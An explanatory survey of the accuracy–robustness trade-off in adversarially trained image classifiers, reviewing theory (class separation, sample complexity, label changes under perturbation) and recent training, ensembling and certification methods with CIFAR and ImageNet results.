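If images of different classes lay very close together, no classifier could label them all correctly and also ignore small changes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close such images are in four datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the L∞ norm. The table gives the smallest distances on a scale from 0 to 1.

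| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The researchers left out a few noisy images and a few duplicates with conflicting labels. Among the remaining images, any two with different labels are more than twice the usual attack budget apart. On CIFAR-10, the closest such pair is about 54/255 apart, and changing both images by 8/255 would bring them only 16/255 closer.

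Yang and colleagues used this separation to construct a classifier that is both accurate and robust. For each class i, it computes

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest image of class i) / r,

and outputs the class with the lowest value. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. A cat image is at distance 0 from the set of cats and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker changes it by less than r, it is less than r from the cats and still more than r from everything else, so the label stays "cat". With the CIFAR-10 figures, an altered cat image is at most 8/255 from the cats and at least 46/255 from any other class.

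Yang and colleagues conclude from this that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in the artificial problem overlap, because the noise in each weak feature can take any value. The bound also requires a budget as large as the distance between the two class means, but the usual budgets for images are far smaller than the measured distances.

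However, these measurements can't rule out a similar overlap in photographs, because a sample from the artificial problem would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs from different classes almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of those features, and the attack needs a budget of only 0.06. Every such pair in the sample would be far apart, yet the bound would still apply to new inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about the full distribution and that they measured only particular images.

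Their classifier also needs every possible cat image, not only those in a training set. A new cat photograph may be at least 0.220 from every training image of another class and even further from every training image of a cat. The construction shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists if the classes are truly separate, but not that anyone could learn it from 50,000 examples.

### How much data robustness needs

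Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it can take far more data than learning an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a problem with d features and two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is yθ plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each feature, where θ is a list of d numbers that the learner doesn't know. A simple learner takes one example (x, y), uses w = yx as its weights, and labels each new input x′ by the sign of w·x′.

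Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. Each weight is then the correct value plus noise five times as large. On ordinary inputs, the noise mostly cancels out over the 10,000 features. For inputs with the label +1, the score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so one example is enough for almost perfect clean accuracy.

An attacker can lower the score of a linear classifier by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so noise in the weights adds up instead of canceling out. The noise raises that sum to about 40,700. With ε = 0.25, the attacker removes about 10,200 from the score and causes an error roughly half the time. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, so the attacker removes only about 5,400 and the score stays positive more than 99.9% of the time.

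In general, this learner needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, so it needs about twice as many examples when the input has four times as many features. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learner can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has a robust accuracy of about 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

The result depends on the data. In a second problem, where every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier can undo small changes by rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values, and robust learning then needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Nearly every pixel in MNIST images is black or white, which may explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy so little on them. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding this kind of rounding step to a network gave nearly the best robust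 accuracy then known for MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.1.

On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks show signs of having too little training data. The table gives results from Yang and colleagues, who tested their networks with 10 steps of PGD at a budget of about 8/255. Dropout is a standard method for reducing overfitting that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
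|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.81% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| TRADES, weight 6, with dropout | 96.60% | 84.69% | 78.81% | 52.32% |

The adversarially trained network is almost perfectly accurate and highly robust on its training images, so it is large enough to be both. Nearly all of the loss appears on new images. Dropout raised both clean and robust accuracy on the test images, so the network had not reached a fundamental limit without it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

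Schmidt and colleagues proved that a learner with few examples can be accurate but not robust. Their theorem doesn't by itself explain the loss of clean accuracy, because it doesn't show that training for robustness makes the learner less accurate.

### Correct examples that increase the error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies a linear problem without noise, where every training example is correct and a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists. Even in this setting, adding more correct examples can make the learned solution worse.

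Suppose the true answer for an input (x₁, x₂, x₃) is x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The learner chooses the weights with the smallest L2 norm among those that fit all its examples.

1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). The first weight is wrong by 1 and the other two are correct.
2. Add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now wrong by only 0.5, but the second, which was correct, is also wrong by 0.5.

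Whether this is an improvement depends on the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero and the average of x₂² is ten times that of x₁², a squared error in the second weight counts ten times as much as one in the first. The average squared error then rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, in units of the average of x₁².

The extra example correctly constrained the first two weights to add up to 1, and the learner split that total evenly because it favours small weights. Adversarial training might have a similar effect. The altered images have correct labels, but fitting them could change the network's behaviour on images unlike any in the training set. In the linear problem, the harm disappears once there are enough examples to determine every weight.

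The proposed remedy is robust self-training, which uses images without labels:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images.
2. Use this model to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

The adversarial examples encourage stable predictions in the new model, and the ordinary model's labels keep those predictions accurate on typical images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in the noiseless linear problem with unlimited unlabelled data, the new model's robust error equals its clean error, which is never higher than the ordinary model's.

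They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs, ten times the size of the labelled training set. The attack used 20 gradient steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Uses unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
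| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy but did not remove the trade-off. The unlabelled images also help an undefended model, so the fair comparison is with ordinary self-training. By that comparison, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 7.9. With smaller perturbation budgets, the self-trained robust models were more accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained models.

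Whether robustness reduces accuracy also depends on the kind of change the network is trained to resist. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network, without extra data, to resist rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Its accuracy under the worst of these changes rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

If a shortage of data causes the loss of accuracy, more data should reduce it. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues, however, reported that adversarial training with an L2 budget improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many.

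Both patterns can occur. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero, provided the budget is small. If the budget is large enough to change the true answer, the loss remains no matter how much data there is. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so neither set of experiments can show what the loss would be with much more data.

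### Whether the true label can change

The usual measure of robust accuracy assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label. If the assumption fails, a model that never changes its answer is wrong about some of the altered images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested the assumption on MNIST with 40 human judges.

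Their program took a digit and found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the original towards that image as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label.

| L∞ budget (scale 0 to 1) | Changed by the program | Changed by hand |
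|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The judges did not give a new label to any of the unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues then showed the altered digits to a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the digits altered by the program, the model's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the judges' label 63% of the time. On those altered by hand, it matched the judges' label 12% of the time. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the model would keep answers that were no longer right.

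Adversarially trained models made more of these errors than undefended ones. On the program's successful changes at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network matched the judges' labels 33% of the time, while a network trained against PGD at the same budget never matched them. At such budgets, a loss of accuracy on some images is unavoidable because the objective is wrong.

These results also weaken the argument from class distances. The closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, more than twice the budget of 0.3, so the dataset counts as separated at that budget. People still changed their answer for about a fifth of the digits. Distances between images in a dataset can therefore overstate how far an image must move before its true label changes.

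For CIFAR-10, the evidence that perturbations can change an image's correct label comes from budgets larger than the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human judges, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. It remains plausible that changes of 8/255 preserve the labels of most images, though perhaps not of those that were ambiguous to begin with.

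### Human vision as an existence proof

Raghunathan and colleagues give a reason to think that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Researchers limit attacks to changes so small that people barely notice them, so a person looking at the images is already such a classifier.

Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks. The models may do better because they use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a classifier can be robust and as accurate as a person, but not that it can also match the best undefended model. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended model reaches 99.50% accuracy, and the last few points might depend on these fragile patterns.

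People also learn from far more than 50,000 small labelled pictures, so their abilities are weak evidence of what a network can learn from CIFAR-10 alone. Their robustness is harder to measure than a network's, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement and the changes that people ignore were usually designed to fool a network. The digits altered by hand were designed to mislead people, and most of them did at a budget of 0.4. Human vision is good evidence that robustness at small budgets is compatible with high accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the loss of accuracy could fall to zero.

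### The inserted-pixel experiment

Some researchers have looked for the cause of the trade-off in how training shapes a network. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) reported raising the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 90.47% to 95.63% without changing its training recipe. The method enlarged each image by inserting rows and columns of constant-valued pixels between the original ones. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD fell from 0.07% to 0.00%.

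Both networks were undefended and had almost no robustness to lose, so the fall of 0.07 points is not evidence of a trade-off, although Bai and colleagues describe the result as accuracy gained at the expense of robustness. The starting accuracy was also low for this network, which typically reaches about 93% on CIFAR-10. Its first layer moved two pixels at a time, a design better suited to larger images, so some of the accuracy gain may have come from enlarging the images.

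The researchers mainly wanted to know where the vulnerability lay. The inserted pixels never changed during training, so training did not teach the network to ignore changes in them. To test whether the attack exploited this, the researchers attacked the enlarged images and then used a mask to reset every inserted pixel to its constant value. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 88.11%. They conclude that the vulnerability came almost entirely from the inserted pixels.

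The result depended heavily on how much they enlarged the image. The table gives accuracy after the mask for four enlargements.

| Enlargement in each direction | Clean accuracy | PGD, then mask | AutoAttack, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 95.13% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 4 times | 95.83% | 12.67% | 35.57% |
| 5 times | 95.63% | 88.11% | 86.25% |
| 8 times | 95.19% | 7.13% | 21.57% |

Clean accuracy was about the same in every row, but the mask restored most of the accuracy in only one. When the image was twice as large, the mask restored almost nothing, so changes to the original pixels were enough to fool the network. Bai and colleagues found that the mask worked worse when the enlargement was a multiple of the first layer's step size. They think the network then becomes less reliant on constant values. Whatever the reason, the gain in accuracy didn't depend on the vulnerability moving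 into the inserted pixels.

Even the 88.11% does not measure robust accuracy, because the attack did not account for the mask. When an image is enlarged to five times its original width and height, 96% of the pixels are inserted ones, and the mask removed much of what the attack changed. In a real system, software would insert the constant pixels after receiving the image, so an attacker would target only the original ones. Bai and colleagues did not run that attack, and they present the mask as a way to study the network, not as a defence. The experiment shows one place where steep gradients can form, but it doesn't show that higher accuracy must create them.

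### Accuracy lost without any gain in robustness

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that current methods waste some accuracy. It examines which training images matter for adversarial training, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It singles out boundary images, which the network classifies correctly but which an attack can push into another class with a tenth of the usual budget, 0.8/255.

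The researchers then weakened the training attack on these images only, either to 0.8/255 or to zero. The network's final robust accuracy hardly changed, but its clean accuracy improved when the weaker attack had a suitable strength. When they weakened the attack on all the other images instead, the network became much less robust.

Wang and colleagues suggest that full-strength attacks on images near the boundary between classes make that boundary more complicated without improving the network's performance on new images. If they are right, some of the clean accuracy lost in standard adversarial training brings no gain in robustness, and that part of the loss is avoidable with the same data and network, whatever limits the distribution sets.

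## Attempts to recover the lost accuracy

A defender can regain some clean accuracy by training against a weaker attack. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five perturbation budgets and tested every model with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
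| 0 (undefended) | 95.09% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 7.12% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 17.95% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 26.78% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 31.29% |

Training at 4/255 instead of 8/255 raises clean accuracy by 4.4 points and lowers robust accuracy by 4.5 points. This trades one for the other along the frontier, the set of best combinations of clean and robust accuracy available with a given network and training set. A remedy improves the frontier only if it gives higher clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy, with the same architecture and data. Two models rarely have exactly the same robust accuracy, so a remedy is usually compared with the model closest to it in robust accuracy.

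The robust accuracies in the table are low for this network. The ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained at 8/255 in *Robust Alignment* reached 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack and 82.92% on clean inputs. A method can therefore look good simply because its designers compared it with a weak baseline.

### More data and computation

Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 training set to generate millions of new images of each class. Adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images rarely repeats a generated image, which leaves less opportunity for robust overfitting.

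A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images reached 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. The same architecture reached 87.49% and 50.96% in *Robust Alignment*, which used only the original images. The training recipes also differ, but clean accuracy rose by about 5 points and robust accuracy by about 16, so the improvement can't come from trading one for the other. A larger network trained with 50 million generated images reached 93.25% and 70.69%.

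The method needs far more computation, both to generate the images and to train on them. Wang and colleagues, who proposed DUCAT, also object that it breaks the usual rule that compared methods must use the same data. This objection matters when judging a training method, but it matters less to a company that can afford the computation.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) measured how robust accuracy depends on network size, amount of data and quality of generated images, and found that earlier record models had used computation inefficiently. The study's best model reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. According to the fitted curves, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, so a large further gain from scale alone would be impractical.

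This forecast extends the curves well beyond the models used to fit them. But in a small test with people, the researchers estimated that human accuracy on images attacked this way also levels off near 90%, because some of the images no longer show their original class. If so, a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change some true labels.

Pretraining on ordinary photographs helps less. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for CIFAR-10. An undefended vision transformer, ViT-B, had a clean accuracy of 96.26%. Adversarial fine-tuning of all its weights gave 85.04% clean and 41.16% robust accuracy, so clean accuracy was still 11 points lower despite pretraining on more than a million extra photographs.

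SAFT updates only the weights with the largest gradients in a trial round of adversarial training, fewer than 5% of the total. With SAFT, ViT-B reached 82.55% clean accuracy and 41.61% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points, while its robust accuracy rose by less than half a point. Fine-tuning all the weights with TRADES gave almost the same robust accuracy (41.38%) and 3.7 points more clean accuracy (86.24%). SAFT reduces peak memory by about 15% but doesn't shorten training, and its designers say it doesn't eliminate the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

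### Changed training objectives

Several recent methods keep the data and network but change the training objective. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) examines methods that penalise a network when its internal features change under attack. Training can reduce this change by moving the altered image's features towards those of the original, which repairs the altered features, or by moving the original's features towards those of the altered image, which damages the clean features.

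The damage shows up as a gradient conflict. Two losses conflict when their gradients with respect to the weights have a negative dot product, so that a small step to reduce one increases the other. With the simple penalty, more than 40% of the network's parameters had conflicting gradients. The proposed method, AR-AT, changes training as follows:

1. Compute z and z′, along with the usual classification loss on each image.
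2. Treat z as a constant in the distance penalty, so that training can reduce the penalty only by changing z′. This is called a stop-gradient.
3. Add a small network that predicts z from z′. It absorbs some of the variation in z′, which changes whenever the attack does.
4. Use separate batch-normalisation layers for unaltered and altered images. These layers rescale values by the mean and spread of the current batch, and shared layers would use a mixture that suits neither kind of image.
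5. After training, classify every image with the layers trained on altered images, so that the user doesn't have to know which images are attacked.

Waseda and colleagues added the main parts one at a time. The table shows results for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Gradient similarity, measured on CIFAR-10, is the cosine between the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss. A negative value means the two gradients conflict.

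| Parts in use | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 82.93% / 46.50% | 60.23% / 19.66% | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47% / 45.21% | 61.55% / 20.15% | 0.68 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35% / 47.96% | 62.41% / 22.45% | 0.14 |
| Both | 85.51% / 49.30% | 67.04% / 22.25% | 0.59 |

On CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient alone brought the two gradients into much closer agreement but slightly lowered both accuracies, so gradient conflict can't fully explain the lost accuracy. Combining the stop-gradient with separate normalisation improved both accuracies on both datasets.

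The result is less clear on a larger network. A WideResNet-34-10 with both changes reached 88.27% clean and 47.98% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training of the somewhat smaller WideResNet-28-10 in *Robust Alignment* gave 87.49% and 50.96%, 0.8 points lower on clean images but 3 points higher under attack. This test left out two further refinements in the full AR-AT method, so the comparison may understate the method's performance.

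Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, deal with conflict by changing the gradient itself. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on unaltered images, g_a the gradient on altered ones, and φ the cosine of the angle between them. The usual approach takes a fixed weighted average of the two. Conflict-aware training chooses a target cosine γ, such as 0.8, and when φ is no higher than γ it updates the weights with

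g = g_a + k · g_c, where k = ‖g_a‖(γ√(1 − φ²) − φ√(1 − γ²)) / (‖g_c‖√(1 − γ²)).

This value of k makes the angle between g and g_c match the target. If the two gradients have equal length and are perpendicular, k is 1.33. If they partly oppose each other, with φ = −0.6, k rises to 1.67, so the unaltered images get more weight as the conflict increases. When φ is above γ, the method uses g_c alone.

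Xue and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two equal and opposite gradients. Their plain average is zero, so training stops. But the formula Xue and colleagues propose gives k = 1 in this case, so g is also zero. Exact opposition is unlikely in a large network, and they report that the method raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Raising γ gives more weight to unaltered images, so it can also trade robustness for clean accuracy. A fair test therefore has to compare models at equal robustness.

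*Robust Alignment* starts from the finding that full-strength attacks on boundary images add almost nothing to robustness. Its training method, RAAT, works as follows:

1. Attack each training image with a budget of 0.8/255 to find the boundary images.
2. Train on boundary images with this weak attack and on the other images with the full 8/255.
3. Make two randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image and attack both.
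4. Blend the two attacked copies, for example 70% of one and 30% of the other. Penalise the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies.

The penalty lets the network's internal response change gradually as the image changes, as long as the label stays the same. It also adds computation, because each image needs two attacked copies and a weak attack to check whether the image lies near a boundary.

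The next table shows the equal-robustness test for AR-AT, with both main parts in use, and for RAAT. Each is compared with the method in *Robust Alignment* that has the closest robust accuracy on the same architecture and dataset. MAIL is a 2021 method that reweights images by their distance from the class boundary, MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies, and Cons-AT penalises differences between two attacked copies of an image. Tiny-ImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

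| Method | Network and dataset | Clean / robust | Nearest rival | Clean / robust | Clean points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-AT | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 67.04% / 22.25% | MAIL | 60.74% / 22.44% | 6.30 |
| RAAT | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.69% / 47.94% | Cons-AT | 83.42% / 47.72% | 0.27 |
| RAAT | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 58.53% / 25.65% | Cons-AT | 58.53% / 25.39% | 0.00 |
| RAAT | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.54% / 51.76% | TRADES | 85.35% / 51.88% | 2.19 |
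| RAAT | WideResNet-28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 49.32% / 21.30% | MART | 45.57% / 21.07% | 3.75 |

AR-AT's gain on CIFAR-100 is large enough to count as an improvement in the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, although the two figures come from different papers and training recipes. RAAT's gains with ResNet-18 are about the size of the variation between training runs. Its 2.19-point gain over TRADES also looks smaller next to ordinary adversarial training, which reached 87.49% clean accuracy on the same network with 0.8 points less robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, RAAT gained 3.75 points over MART, but Cons-AT had higher clean accuracy than either (50.12%), with 0.7 points less robustness than RAAT.

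Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, blame the loss of accuracy on learning hard adversarial examples too thoroughly. Like RAAT, their method encourages the network's response to change smoothly with the input. *Robust Alignment* lists their method at 82.27% clean and 50.75% robust accuracy for a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. ReBAT, a 2023 method, scored almost the same, with 82.09% and 50.72%. A version of RAAT built on ReBAT reached 82.76% and 51.65%.

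A 2021 method in the same list, which averages the network's weights over training and learns from other models' predictions, had 84.06% clean accuracy and 49.82% robust accuracy. The 2026 version of RAAT is 1.3 points lower on clean accuracy and 1.8 points higher on robust accuracy. That is only a little better than changing the training budget, which trades one point of clean accuracy for one point of robust accuracy.

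The differences may be this small partly because the methods fail on the same images. The DUCAT paper used PGD to attack models trained with four forms of adversarial training. For more than 80% of test images, either all four models resisted the attack or all four failed, so a new training objective can change the outcome for only a small share of images. The paper also estimates that methods without extra data have gained about one point of robust accuracy a year since 2018 and still typically lose more than 10 points of clean accuracy.

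The evidence also comes from tests on small images. Waseda and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the largest dataset in *Robust Alignment* was Tiny-ImageNet. Neither paper shows whether the gains would persist on full ImageNet or in the very large networks that have achieved the highest robustness.

### Combining or editing finished models

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine an accurate undefended network with a robust one without retraining either. In the simplest version of this idea, the combined probabilities are

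a · p + (1 − a) · q,

where p comes from the robust network, q from the accurate one, and a is a fixed weight. Suppose a is 0.75 and the robust network hesitates over an unaltered picture of a cat, with 40% for "cat" and 50% for "dog". If the accurate network gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1%, the combined figures are 55% and 38%, which corrects the error.

Under attack, the accurate network may give "dog" 100%. If the robust network still gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, the combined result is 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog". In general, even if the accurate network is completely fooled, the combined result is still correct when the robust network's lead for the true class is more than (1 − a)/a, where a is the robust network's weight. In this example a is 0.75, so the lead must be more than one third.

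The method therefore works best if the robust network is much more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Robust networks already tend to behave this way, even under attack, and MixedNUTS strengthens the tendency by transforming the scores before mixing them, using only three tunable parameters. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points under attacks designed for the combined model.

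The combined system sacrifices far less robustness than changing the training budget would for the same gain in accuracy. However, the comparison doesn't hold architecture and data equal, because the system includes a second network, which may have been trained on other images. The user also has to run both networks on every input.

MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) edits a single adversarially trained network. For each internal feature, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. It then replaces values within a chosen multiple of σ of the mean with μ and leaves the others unchanged. These small variations contribute little to the classification of ordinary images, but an attacker can use many of them together. The table shows the effect on three record models under AutoAttack, at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

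| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.68% → 93.60% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% → 75.13% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% → 78.80% | 59.56% → 62.12% |

With the architecture and training data unchanged, robustness rises by about two points and clean accuracy falls by a tenth of a point. This looks like a slight improvement in the tradeoff between the two, and it holds on ImageNet as well as CIFAR. It does little for clean accuracy directly, though a developer could trade the added robustness for some.

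Inside the band around the mean, the output doesn't change with the input, so the gradient is zero and an attacker may need BPDA to approximate a useful one. The gains are small enough that a modestly better attack could remove them.

### One model for several threat levels

Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network (TCN) takes the expected attack budget as a second input. A small added network turns the budget ε into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of internal features F(x), which become

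(1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε).

During training, the program picks an attack budget at random, attacks the images within that budget, and gives the network the budget as an input. It picks a budget of zero more often than the others to protect accuracy on unattacked images. The parts added to the network increase the number of weights by 4.6% and the computation per image by less than 0.1%.

The table compares TCN with five separately trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, each tested at its own training budget.

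| Model | Attack | 0/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate models | PGD | 95.09% | 86.80% | 79.28% | 65.51% | 43.10% |
| TCN, given the true budget | PGD | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
| TCN, always given 8/255 | PGD | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% |
| TCN, always given 0 | PGD | 93.85% | 86.60% | 74.50% | 44.93% | 11.68% |
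| Five separate models | AutoAttack | 95.09% | 83.65% | 75.03% | 56.07% | 31.29% |
| TCN, given the true budget | AutoAttack | 93.85% | 84.25% | 73.92% | 54.66% | 25.28% |

Given the true attack budget, TCN reaches 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy, but at different settings. A deployed system wouldn't know an attacker's budget. If it is set for no attack and faces one at 8/255, accuracy falls to 11.68%. Hou and Liu leave estimating an unknown budget to future work, and an attacker could try to fool the estimator.

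The fair comparison therefore uses a fixed setting of 8/255. Under PGD, TCN still does better than the model trained at 8/255 on both clean and altered images. Under AutoAttack, however, its robust accuracy is only 25.28%. Interpolating between the models trained at 2/255 and 4/255 suggests that ordinary adversarial training with the same robust accuracy would have a clean accuracy of about 89.0%, compared with TCN's 87.44%. On this test, TCN falls below the existing frontier between clean and robust accuracy.

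Hou and Liu write that TCN matches or surpasses the best separate model at every budget under all three attacks they tried, but their AutoAttack results contradict this. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, TCN's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 24.47%, compared with 37.51% for the separate model. On Tiny-ImageNet, TCN trailed even under PGD, with 21.82% compared with 39.61%.

TCN can still be useful to someone who wants to change the setting without retraining, such as a service that raises it when attacks seem likely. Hou and Liu also tested TCN on a news classifier attacked by TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. The most heavily defended ordinary model had 93.1% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points below the undefended model, and 23.3% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.9% for the undefended model. TCN regained one of those 1.1 points when given the correct attack strength,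 but its accuracy under the strongest attack was 19.8%.

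## What other defences cost

Instead of using adversarial training, a defender can classify several noisy copies of each input and take a vote, clean the input before classifying it, reject suspicious inputs, or make the classifier harder to probe. These methods may lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, delay the answer or raise false alarms. Only voting over noisy copies comes with a proof of robustness.

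### Randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, a program makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. A small deliberate change to the input shifts all the noisy copies slightly, so it can change only some of the votes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how large a change must be to overturn the result.

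Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If p is above one half, no change with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ is 0.5 and p is at least 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could move a single pixel value by 163 of the 255 steps, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by almost 3 steps.

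The formula comes from the worst classifier that fits the observed votes. A change of size d does the most damage when the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the change. The share of votes for the original label then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.32 could lower the share from 90% to 74%, and one of 0.64 could lower it to 50%. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images.

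Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues classified 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common label, then another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p with 99.9% confidence. If the limit was below one half, the program returned no label. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the program labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. The table shows how this accuracy changes with the noise.

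| Noise σ | CIFAR-10, clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | ImageNet, clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 0% | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 67% | 49% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 57% | 46% | 37% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 44% | 38% | 33% |

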